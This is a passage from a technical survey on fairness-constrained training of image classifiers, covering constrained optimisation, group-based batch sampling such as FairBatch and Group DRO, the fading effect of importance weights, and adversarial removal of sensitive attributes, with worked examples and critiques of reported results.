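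Using a second batch can remove the bias without dropping the squared term. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ is $d\,\nabla d$. If $d$ is estimated from one batch and $\nabla d$ from another, the two errors are independent, so the product is correct on average, though still noisy.

### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared several algorithms that work from random batches. They used US census data, with no images, and a network with only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, but the optimisation problem has the same form as in image recognition. They reviewed the theory and found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this problem, because neural networks are neither convex nor smooth, and the constraints are inequalities that can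 only be estimated from samples. Each proof in the literature assumes that at least one of these difficulties is absent.

The main task was to predict whether residents of Oklahoma earn over $50,000, with race reduced to white and non-white. The constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses. Kliachkin and colleagues estimated this difference using equal numbers from each group to reduce noise. Two augmented Lagrangian methods gave the best compromise. One of them uses separate samples for the constraint and its gradient, and adds a term that keeps the weights close to a running average of their past values. On test data, this method reduced their measure of equalized odds, which for two groups is half the gap defined earlier, from 0.155 under ordinary training to 0.108. Error rose from 20.9% to 22.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

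Another algorithm, the switching subgradient method, checks the constraint at each step. If the violation is too large, the step reduces the violation; otherwise, it reduces the loss. Kliachkin and colleagues report that this method satisfied the training constraint best, but elsewhere they say it favoured the loss. Its equalized odds measure was 0.168, no better than ordinary training. If it did satisfy the constraint, this is another example of the surrogate problem, because equal losses did not produce equal error rates.

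Fixed penalties did better in the second task than in the first. The second task had five groups defined by marital status in Virginia. A penalty with a carefully tuned weight performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, although one group's gap eventually exceeded the limit on test data. The results were sensitive to the weight, and tuning it took extra runs. Multipliers are therefore worth using more for convenience and for meeting a stated target than for better final models.

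### Building the constraint into the network

A penalty or a multiplier encourages the network to meet the constraint but can't force it to. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer that does. It takes the network's raw outputs for a whole batch and replaces them with the closest set of outputs that satisfies the constraint:

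$$g(z) = \arg\min_{p}\; \lVert p - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\bar p_0 - \bar p_1\big| \le \epsilon$$

Here $z$ holds the logits, the raw outputs that a sigmoid turns into probabilities, and $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ are the group averages after the correction.

With one attribute and two groups, the solution adds one constant to every output in group 0 and another to every output in group 1. Suppose a batch has 192 images from group 0 with a mean logit of 1.0, and 64 from group 1 with a mean of 0.2. For $\epsilon = 0$, the layer lowers group 0 by 0.2 and raises group 1 by 0.6, so both means become 0.8. The smaller group moves further because shifting fewer outputs adds less to the total squared distance.

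Adding a constant to a group's outputs amounts to giving that group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues set such thresholds after training, whereas here the network trains with the correction in place. In the backward pass, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap, and the network learns from the rest. Like separate thresholds, the layer needs each person's $s$ at prediction time. It also makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, so the same photograph can get a different prediction in a different batch.

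The guarantee has conditions. It covers average outputs, and Troxell and colleagues say that these are stand-ins for parity in actual decisions. If every batch meets the limit, the gap over all the data is at most

$$\epsilon + \Delta_p\, R \left(\frac{1}{\bar p} + \frac{1}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

where $\bar p$ is now group 0's overall share of the data, $\Delta_p$ is the largest deviation from that share in any batch, and $R$ is the largest group average in absolute value. When every batch has the same mix of groups, the second term vanishes and the guarantee is exact. When the mix varies, it weakens quickly. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, equal groups, $R = 2$ and batches that stray by 5 percentage points, the bound is 0.401.

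Small batches at prediction time need a different procedure, since a batch of one has no gap to correct. Troxell and colleagues reuse the multiplier. A batch may violate the limit, but violations raise the multiplier, which strengthens later corrections. They prove that the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, is at most $\epsilon$ in the long run if some sequence of outputs could have met the limit throughout. This bound does not apply to any particular day's predictions, and the average matches the gap over all the data only if the mix of groups is stable.

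They tested the layer on two image tasks with five kinds of network. On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling, and the average logits had to be nearly equal across gender and race. On FairFace, the task was to tell whether a person is over 30. These are the accuracies for two of the networks, ResNet-18 and the more recent Swin-T.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, Swin-T | FairFace, ResNet-18 | FairFace, Swin-T |
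|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer present during training | 90.4% | 91.8% | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| Same correction after training only | 88.5% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 50.1% | 55.0% | 55.1% |

Training with the layer gave higher accuracy than correcting the outputs afterwards on all five networks and both datasets, by up to 4.3 points. This is decent evidence that a network can adapt to a constraint imposed during training. The table gives only overall accuracies, so it doesn't show which groups gained.

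The penalty's collapse to roughly chance level is less informative than it looks, because Troxell and colleagues chose the smallest weight that satisfied extremely tight tolerances, 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace. A network that gives every image the same output satisfies any such limit, and minibatch noise may have pushed the networks toward that solution. In a batch with 128 images per group and logits that vary with a standard deviation of 2, the estimated gap fluctuates by about 0.25 even when the true gap is zero. That is 250 times the CelebA tolerance, and a network can bring such a penalty close to zero only by giving all images nearly the same output.

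## Choosing each training batch by group

Training can also reduce group disparities by changing which images go into each batch while keeping the loss the same, whereas methods that use penalties and multipliers change the loss and draw images at random. FairALM comes close to changing the batches, because giving a group more weight has the same effect, on average, as drawing its images more often.

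### Sampling as a change of objective

Ordinary training gives each of the $n$ images the same chance of entering a batch. Suppose instead that image $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each draw. Averaged over all possible batches, the batch gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla_\theta \ell_i\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i = \nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\ell_i$$

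The batch gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a reweighted loss. If every image in a cell is equally likely to be drawn, and the cell gets a share $q_{y,s}$ of all draws, training minimises $\sum_{y,s} q_{y,s} L_{y,s}$. Ordinary training uses $q_{y,s} = n_{y,s}/n$.

Drawing images uniformly and weighting their losses gives the same objective but noisier gradients. If a cell holds 1% of the images but should count for half the loss, about 72% of uniformly drawn batches of 32 contain no image from it, and each one that does appear has a weight of 50. Sampling by group instead puts an average of 16 images from the cell in each batch. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that this noise can change where training ends up. In their one-parameter example, the data holds two groups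 in the ratio 9 to 1, the target mix is 4 to 6, and the step size is 0.5. Near the better of two minima, their formulas imply that each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the minimum by 0.55 under sampling and by 1.30 under weighting. Training therefore stays near that minimum with sampling but drifts to the worse one with weighting.

Sampling by group has its own drawback, because it repeats images from small groups and a large network can memorise them. If each of the four combinations of hair colour and sex in CelebA's blond-hair task gets a quarter of the draws, each of the 1,387 images of blond men appears about 29 times in as many draws as one ordinary pass through the data.

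A fixed rule sets each group's share of the batch before training, usually based on the number of images in each group. It may cut the larger groups to the size of the smallest, repeat images from the smaller groups, or draw from every cell equally often. But a cell's size is a poor predictor of how badly the model will perform on it. In *FairBatch*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regression on US census records and measured the equal opportunity gap between men and women. A standard fixed reweighting raised the gap from 5.4 to 13.4 percentage points. Their own rule, which adapts the shares during training, lowered it to 1.1 points and kept accuracy within 0.1 points of ordinary training.

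### How FairBatch sets the shares

FairBatch consists of two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary gradient descent on whatever batches arrive. The outer one adjusts the sampling shares after each epoch to shrink the gap. For equal opportunity with two groups there is one number to adjust, the share $\lambda$ of draws that go to positive images from group 0. (In this method $\lambda$ is a share, not a multiplier.) Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the fractions of positive and negative images in the data, and $L_0$ the average loss on negative images. The problem is

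$$\min_{0 \le \lambda \le \pi_1} \big|L_{1,0}(\theta_\lambda) - L_{1,1}(\theta_\lambda)\big|$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta\; \lambda L_{1,0}(\theta) + (\pi_1 - \lambda) L_{1,1}(\theta) + \pi_0 L_0(\theta)$$

Positive images keep their total share $\pi_1$, and $\lambda$ only divides it between the groups. Equalized odds adds a second share for the negative class and takes the larger of the two gaps:

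$$\min_{\lambda_0,\,\lambda_1} \max\Big\{\big|L_{0,0} - L_{0,1}\big|,\; \big|L_{1,0} - L_{1,1}\big|\Big\}$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta\; \lambda_0 L_{0,0} + (\pi_0 - \lambda_0) L_{0,1} + \lambda_1 L_{1,0} + (\pi_1 - \lambda_1) L_{1,1}$$

For demographic parity the method shifts draws between the positive and negative images of the same group.

The outer step looks only at which loss is larger:

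$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(L_{1,1} - L_{1,0}\big)$$

If group 0 has the higher loss on positive images, its share rises by $\alpha$. Otherwise, its share falls by $\alpha$. One sentence in the paper states the opposite direction, but the formula matches both the pseudocode for equalized odds and the stated aim of drawing more from the disadvantaged group. When there are several gaps, FairBatch updates only the share for the largest one. Computing the exact gradient would require inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which takes far too much computation for a network, and Roh and colleagues argue that each share mainly affects its own gap.

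Suppose the positive images from group 0 make up 10% of the data and those from group 1 make up 40%. Their losses are 0.30 and 0.10, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. As long as group 0 has the higher loss, the shares move like this:

| Epochs completed | Share of group 0's positives | Share of group 1's positives | Average images of each in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 3.2 and 12.8 |
| 1 | 11% | 39% | 3.5 and 12.5 |
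| 2 | 12% | 38% | 3.8 and 12.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 37% | 4.2 and 11.8 |
| 4 | 14% | 36% | 4.5 and 11.5 |
| 5 | 15% | 35% | 4.8 and 11.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 6.4 and 9.6 |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 8 and 8 |

The sampling rule aims for equal losses rather than equal shares. If group 0's loss stays higher, its share keeps rising. The two groups' shares are then equal at 25% after 15 epochs, when a batch has 8 positive images from each group and 16 negative ones, and after 40 epochs the network would train on no positive images from group 1. If the losses become equal when group 0's share is 18%, the share stays around 18%.

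The size of the gap has no effect on the step, so losses of 0.30 and 0.29 would give the same table. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters. Roh and colleagues searched values between 0.0001 and 0.05. Moving a share by 15 percentage points takes 1,500 epochs at the smallest value and three at the largest.

A group's share of the batch accumulates past violations much as a multiplier does, with two practical advantages. Unlike FairALM's weight on a group, the share can't go below zero. FairBatch also compares losses over the whole training set, which avoids most of the noise in a minibatch. In tests with logistic regression, this comparison made each batch take about 1.5 times as long.

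However, the pseudocode compares training losses, so the surrogate problem remains. This seems avoidable, since the outer step could count actual mistakes, as Cotter and colleagues' multiplier update does.

### What the theory covers

Roh and colleagues prove that a single gap is a quasi-convex function of $\lambda$, meaning that it falls to a minimum and then rises. Intuitively, more weight on one cell lowers that cell's loss and raises the other's, so the difference between them moves in one direction. Steps of size $\alpha$ therefore bring $\lambda$ to within $\alpha$ of its best value and keep it there.

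The proof assumes that gradient descent solves the inner problem exactly for every $\lambda$. It also needs one of two conditions. Either the inner loss contains only the two terms that $\lambda$ trades off, or the losses are twice differentiable and the weighted inner loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. Equal opportunity doesn't meet the first condition because its inner loss also includes the negative images. Deep networks typically don't meet the second, since their weights can usually be changed in some direction without changing the loss. Roh and colleagues say they have no guarantee for non-convex problems, and none for equalized odds or demographic parity, which involve more than one gap.

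With more than two groups, FairBatch compares each group only with the next one on the list, so small gaps can add up. If five groups each differ from their neighbour by 2 points, the first and last may differ by 8.

### The evidence on images

Roh and colleagues tested FairBatch on images by fine-tuning pre-trained ResNet18 and GoogLeNet on UTKFace. Race was the sensitive attribute, and the target was either gender or one of four age bands. The comparison method, "cutting", discards images until every group is the size of the smallest. Each entry gives accuracy followed by the equalized odds gap, in per cent. This gap is the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, so it isn't comparable with the averages that other papers report.

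| Network and target | Original | Cutting | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, gender | 89.3 / 8.6 | 59.2 / 9.9 | 89.4 / 6.3 |
| GoogLeNet, gender | 88.8 / 10.5 | 60.6 / 7.6 | 89.1 / 6.1 |
| ResNet18, age | 72.2 / 31.1 | 46.6 / 13.9 | 75.8 / 22.0 |
| GoogLeNet, age | 74.6 / 29.4 | 49.5 / 16.8 | 74.1 / 20.2 |

FairBatch reduced the gap in all four cases and lowered accuracy by at most half a point. The smallest reduction, 2.3 points for ResNet18 on gender, is less than twice the spread between runs, but the two reductions on age are about 9 points each.

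Cutting is a weak baseline. An accuracy of 59% on a two-class task is not far above guessing, and a pre-trained network shouldn't need many faces to do better, so something probably went wrong in the fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues also write that both methods reduced the gap, but cutting raised it from 8.6 to 9.9 points for ResNet18 on gender. They don't compare adapting the shares with drawing equally from every cell without discarding images, so they can't show whether adapting the shares helps. They also don't report accuracy for each group. All their other experiments use logistic regression on synthetic data, census records or criminal-justice records, where the theory is much more likely to apply.

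### When the labels are wrong

A rule that draws more from cells with high loss will also draw more from cells with many wrong labels. A common defence against wrong labels is to discard the examples with the highest loss, but Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, show that this can hurt a small cell. In criminal-justice records, the smallest cell had the highest loss at every epoch, so the defence would discard its examples first. When they flipped some of the training labels, discarding high-loss examples improved accuracy but widened the gaps between groups.

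Their remedy combines the two rules. After each epoch, the program sorts all examples by loss and accepts them starting from the lowest, skipping any that would take a cell over its permitted share. FairBatch then updates the shares. If a cell ends up with fewer examples than its share allows, the program draws those examples more often to make up the difference. Finding the best selection is a version of the knapsack problem and intractable in general, but the greedy version takes little more time than sorting. The method needs an estimate of the fraction of clean labels, which the experiments assume is known. The tests again use only logistic regression. The method is still untested on images, but it is relevant to them given the labelling errors in Fitzpatrick17k.

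### Putting the weight on the worst cell

FairBatch's inner problem limits levelling down, even though the method selects shares only by the gap. Suppose two equally large cells could have losses of either 0.30 and 0.10 or 0.30 and 0.30. Adding a gap penalty with a weight of 1 to the average loss favours the second pair, because $0.30 + 0$ is less than $0.20 + 0.20$. FairBatch would never choose that pair as long as both cells have a positive share, since any weighted sum of the losses is lower for the first. It can still raise one cell's loss to lower another's, and the protection holds only for training losses and exact minimisation.

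Two other methods drop the gap altogether and aim at the worst loss. Sagawa and colleagues call theirs group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{c}\, L_c(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\, \max_{q}\, \sum_c q_c L_c(\theta)$$

where $c$ runs over the cells and the weights $q_c$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the worst $q$ puts everything on the cell with the highest loss. Jumping straight to that cell at every step made training unstable in some of their tests, so they shift the weights gradually:

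$$q_c \leftarrow \frac{q_c\, e^{\eta L_c}}{\sum_{c'} q_{c'}\, e^{\eta L_{c'}}}$$

Unlike FairBatch's step, this one depends on how far apart the losses are. With losses of 0.30 and 0.10 and $\eta = 0.01$, each update raises the ratio of the two weights by 0.2%. If the losses stayed at those values, the ratio would be 7.4 times as large after 1,000 updates. The extra computation takes less than 5% of the running time.

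If the losses are convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but such weights may not exist for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples where the best achievable worst loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting gives a worst loss of 1.0. FairBatch has the same weakness, because for each $\lambda$ its inner problem minimizes a weighted sum of losses.

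On CelebA, drawing equally from every cell, which keeps the weights fixed, achieved much of Group DRO's gain in worst-cell accuracy over ordinary training. In the 2019 experiments with blond hair as the target, after a search over settings for each method, accuracy on the worst cell was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with equal draws and 88.9% with Group DRO. Average accuracy was 94.9% with ordinary training and 92.9% with each of the other two. Group DRO's 5.6-point advantage over equal draws is about one and a half times its standard error, so it is only suggestive evidence for adapting the weights. The evidence is better on a language task, where equal draws did worse than ordinary training on the worst cell (64.8% against 66.4%) while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

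Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, pursue the same aim by sampling. At each step their program finds the group with the highest loss on a separate comparison set, draws a new example from that group, and takes one gradient step on it. At the end it returns the average of all the parameter values along the way. For convex losses, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most

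$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $W$ bounds how far the parameters can move, $L$ now bounds the size of the gradients, and $R$ bounds the error in the measured group losses. More steps shrink the first term, but the second shrinks only with more data, and the smallest group limits how far it can fall.

Abernethy and colleagues present this as levelling up, since the objective accepts harm to one group only if the worst-off group gains. It can still harm every other group, however. On two small tabular datasets, the worst group's loss fell over time while the losses of other groups typically rose. With only two groups and convex losses, the min-max rule reaches the same model as an exact FairBatch-style search for the smallest gap, because shifting weight towards the worse-off group lowers its loss until the two losses are equal. The approaches differ when there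 are more groups, or when a gap between better-served groups can close only if those groups do worse. To keep one very hard group from dominating training, Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing from the whole population with some probability $p$ and from the worst group otherwise.

They ran no tests on images. Their only neural network was small and predicted hospital readmission for patients with diabetes. It did better on the worst age group than a network trained the ordinary way. A related method, *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2021), performed about as well once both had been tuned. It is meant for deciding what data to collect, where adaptive sampling is arguably most useful, because new images of a group don't have the drawbacks of repeated ones.

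Sampling also has an advantage over weighting under differential privacy, a guarantee that the model reveals very little about whether any one person's data was in the training set. The usual method caps the gradient from each example and adds noise. If an example from a rare group has a weight of 10, the cap may cut its contribution back to that of any other example. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) therefore uses Group DRO's weights as batch shares, so a group with weight 0.4 supplies 40% of the batch. Drawing more often from a small group would weaken its members' privacy, so the method lowers the cap for that group. The paper reports much higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. Very small groups still have limited influence, because the privacy guarantee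 restricts how much any few people can contribute.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

All these methods change how much each cell counts, which may make no difference in a large network after long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with weights on the two classes that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the networks that put more weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment with 500 epochs and also found that the effect of the weights faded.

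Weights matter when a model must make mistakes somewhere, because they determine where. A network that classifies every training image correctly has no such choice to make. Cross-entropy still isn't zero at that point, and training continues to lower it by making the network more confident. For an image that the network already classifies correctly by a margin $m$, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. With a weight $v$ it becomes

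$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln v)}$$

So a weight acts like a fixed deduction from the margin, and even a weight of 256 deducts only 5.5. Margins can grow without limit, so the deduction matters less as they grow. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, earlier theory shows that gradient descent converges to the boundary furthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so weighting or repeating images doesn't move it. Discarding images can move it, because that may remove the nearest ones.

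Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formalized this explanation for deep networks. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including those of Group DRO. They showed that if a network has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data, all such methods end up close to the result of ordinary training.

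This means that adaptive rules lose both the effect of their weights and the signal that sets them. If two cells have training losses of 0.0003 and 0.0001, FairBatch still raises the first cell's sampling rate by a full step, even though the model classifies every training image in both cells correctly and the real gap may appear only in new images.

### Restoring the effect

Sagawa and colleagues ran into the problem on CelebA and got round it by keeping the network from fitting its training set. They tried a penalty on large weights 1,000 times the default, and separately stopped training after a small number of epochs. These are their 2019 test accuracies for blond hair, in per cent:

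| Training regime | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst cell | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default penalty, trained to convergence | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Under the default settings, Group DRO did not change the worst cell's accuracy. With either restriction, it more than doubled that cell's accuracy, while average accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. The restrictions did not help the worst cell when used with ordinary training.

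The fading isn't always complete. On Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, Group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, write that Group DRO brought no improvement in this case, but their table lists 76.9% accuracy on the worst cell, against 60.0% for ordinary training. The theory describes the end point of very long training, and real training may stop well short of it.

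The amount of restriction matters a great deal. According to Zhai and colleagues, a small penalty that hardly affects training accuracy doesn't help, which fits with Sagawa and colleagues having to restrict the model far more than the default does. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They also point out that if the effect of a group's weight depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, a developer can't tell from the weight alone how much the group will count, and so has to search over both.

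A restricted network may still overfit the small cells more than the large ones. On Waterbirds, even with a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest cell, which has 56 training images, but only 1.0 point below in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_c}$ to each cell's loss, where $n_c$ is the cell's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, and then pick the cell with the highest total. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a cell with 56 images. The adjustment raised worst-cell accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

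A more direct remedy is to measure the losses on images that the network doesn't train on, as Abernethy and colleagues do with their comparison set. A cell whose training images the network has memorised will still show a high loss on these images. But this doesn't restore the effect of the sampling weights, so a network that fits every training image may still do badly on a cell however often the program draws from it. Held-out losses therefore work best with early stopping, and can also be used to decide when to stop. They use up scarce images, though, and a small held-out set gives imprecise measurements. With 180 held-out images from a cell and a true accuracy of 88%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points.

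Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, learn a separate weight for every training example, guided by a small set of images whose labels are free of group bias. They train a collection of models for each group and pull the collections towards a common centre. They report better fairness and accuracy than earlier selection methods on benchmark datasets. The guiding set's loss is also part of the network's objective, so the network can overfit that set too, and someone must first find labels known to be fair. The method requires heavy computation for image recognition, since ten models for each of two groups means training twenty networks at once.

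## Adversarial training to remove the sensitive attribute

Penalties and sampling rules change how much each group's errors count, but the network can still infer the sensitive attribute from the image and use it. Adversarial training aims to learn a representation, the vector $z = E(x)$ produced by an encoder $E$, that helps to predict the class $y$ but doesn't allow any classifier to predict the attribute $s$. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict $s$ from $z$, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

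### Two kinds of invariance

Overall invariance means that $z$ has the same distribution in every group:

$$p(z \mid s=0) = p(z \mid s=1)$$

Any classifier built on $z$ then satisfies demographic parity, because its predictions depend on the image only through $z$. This holds even for later tasks that the developer did not anticipate.

Invariance within each class asks for the same match among images that share a class:

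$$p(z \mid y, s=0) = p(z \mid y, s=1) \quad \text{for every } y$$

If the distribution of $z$ within each class is the same across groups, any classifier built on $z$ satisfies equalized odds. If this holds only for the positive class, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity. Both results apply only to the label $y$ that defines the classes, so a classifier built on an encoder that meets the condition for smiling may still have unequal error rates for wavy hair.

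With two classes, if the positive class is more common in one group, no useful encoder can make $z$ independent of group both overall and within each class. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. If $z$ has the same distribution for both groups within each class, the vectors for women are a 24:76 mixture of the "blond" and "not blond" distributions, and the vectors for men are a 2:98 mixture of the same two. The mixtures match only if the "blond" and "not blond" distributions are identical, and then $z$ carries no information about hair colour.

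Neither property guarantees equal accuracy across groups. If a classifier identifies 70% of blond people and correctly rejects 95% of the others, among both women and men, its accuracy can be 89% for women and 94.5% for men. This happens because blond people, whom it misclassifies more often, are more common among women.

### One training step

The usual training method comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), where it was designed to adapt a network trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated digits, to another, such as street photographs of digits. There, $s$ was the collection an image came from. Fairness researchers use gender, age or race instead.

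Let $g$ be the part of the network that predicts the class (the class head) and $h$ the adversary, with losses $L$ and $L_A$. The objective is

$$\min_{E,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L\big(g(E(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \gamma\, L_A\big(h(E(x)),\,s\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Because of the minus sign, the adversary reaches its maximum by making $L_A$ small, while the encoder tries to make $L_A$ large. One step goes as follows.

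1. The encoder turns a batch of images into vectors.
2. The class head predicts $y$ from each vector, and the adversary predicts $s$.
3. The class head takes a gradient step that lowers $L$, and the adversary takes one that lowers $L_A$.
4. Both gradients continue back towards the encoder. On the way, the adversary's gradient passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\gamma$. This layer has no effect in the forward direction.
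5. The encoder's parameters move by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,(\nabla_\theta L - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_A)$.

Suppose that, for one weight in the encoder, the class loss has a slope of 0.3 and the adversary's loss has a slope of 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the combined slope is −0.2, so the weight goes up and both losses rise. This makes the attribute harder for the adversary to predict but reduces classification accuracy somewhat. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the combined slope is +0.05, so the weight goes down and both losses fall.

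Early in training the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. In their 2014 tests, the method raised accuracy on digits blended into colour photographs from 57.5% to 81.5% without using class labels for those images. It failed to adapt a classifier from plain handwritten digits to street numbers.

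This procedure trains the encoder for overall invariance. For invariance within each class, the adversary can receive $y$ as an extra input, so that the encoder is not rewarded for removing differences that $y$ already explains. Another option is to train a separate adversary for each class, as CFair does according to *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022).

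### Confusion losses and mutual information

Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, but the goal is to make it uncertain. With two groups, an adversary that gives the true group a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If it gives the true group only 0.1, its loss is 2.30, which is better under the encoder's objective. But an adversary that is reliably wrong shows that $z$ still reveals the group, because swapping its answers gives the correct group.

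Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, replace the reversed loss with a confusion loss. For $K$ groups, with $h_k(z)$ as the probability that the adversary gives to group $k$, it is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log h_k(z)$$

The encoder's loss is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the adversary's output, and it is lowest when the adversary gives every group the same probability. With two groups, the loss is 0.69 when the adversary gives one group a probability of 0.5, and 1.20 when it gives 0.1 or 0.9, so the encoder does not lower its loss by making the adversary confidently wrong. Training alternates between training the adversary until it stops improving and updating the encoder. The losses are weighted by the inverse of each category's frequency. Without these weights, an adversary with no information would output each group's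 share of the data, and equal probabilities would be the wrong target.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $s$:

$$I(z; s) = H(s) - H(s \mid z)$$

The encoder can't change $H(s)$, the entropy of the attribute, so lowering $I$ means raising $H(s \mid z)$, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once $z$ is known. Computing $H(s \mid z)$ requires the true probability of each group given $z$, which Kim and colleagues estimate with the adversary's output. They keep the gradient reversal and add a term that rewards the encoder when the adversary's output has high entropy.

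They tested this on training sets with a planted bias. In one, all the dogs were bright and all the cats dark; in another, all the women were under 30 and all the men 40 or over. The test images had the opposite pairing. These are the 2018 accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Dog or cat, colours swapped | Gender, ages swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0 | 59.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 83.6 | not tested |
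| Confusion loss | 85.3 | 63.7 |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.4 | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | 90.3 | 68.0 |

Gradient reversal and an uncertainty term evidently work better together than either does alone. The gains must come from making the network rely less on colour and more on shape, rather than from removing all information about brightness. Brightness determines the species in this training set, so a vector with no information about brightness would have none about species either.

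### Matching the adversary to a fairness measure

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary only the network's final output for demographic parity, and the output together with the true class for equalized odds. They also change the update. Plain subtraction of the two gradients can still help the adversary. If the class loss has gradient $(1, 2)$ and the adversary's loss has gradient $(0, 1)$, then with $\gamma = 1$ the difference is $(1, 1)$, and a step against it lowers the adversary's loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove the part of the class gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient:

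$$\nabla L \;-\; \operatorname{proj}_{\nabla L_A} \nabla L \;-\; \gamma\,\nabla L_A$$

In the example this gives $(1, 0) - (0, 1) = (1, -1)$, and a step against it raises the adversary's loss.

Their only test of equalized odds used census data and logistic regression. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates for predicting high income fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. Almost all of the change came from men, whose rate dropped from 63.3% to 56.5%, while the rate for women went from 55.1% to 55.4%. The gap in false positive rates also narrowed, partly because the rate for women rose from 2.5% to 6.5%.

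An adversary that sees only the output places no limit on what $z$ contains, so a new class head trained on the same encoder may use the attribute freely. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, give the adversary $z$ itself for this reason. Their method, LAFTR, also scores the adversary differently. For demographic parity the score is

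$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(z) \mid s=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(z) \mid s=0\big]$$

This is the share of group 1 that the adversary assigns to group 1, minus the share of group 0 that it assigns to group 1. The adversary maximises $V$ and the encoder minimises it.

The best adversary's score is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on $z$, because a classifier with a gap of $\Delta$ can itself be used as an adversary, with its predictions swapped if necessary, and would score exactly $\Delta$. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives $y$, and its score is the sum of the same between-group difference over the classes. The best score is then an upper limit on the true positive gap plus the false positive gap, which equals twice $\Delta_{\text{EOdds}}$.

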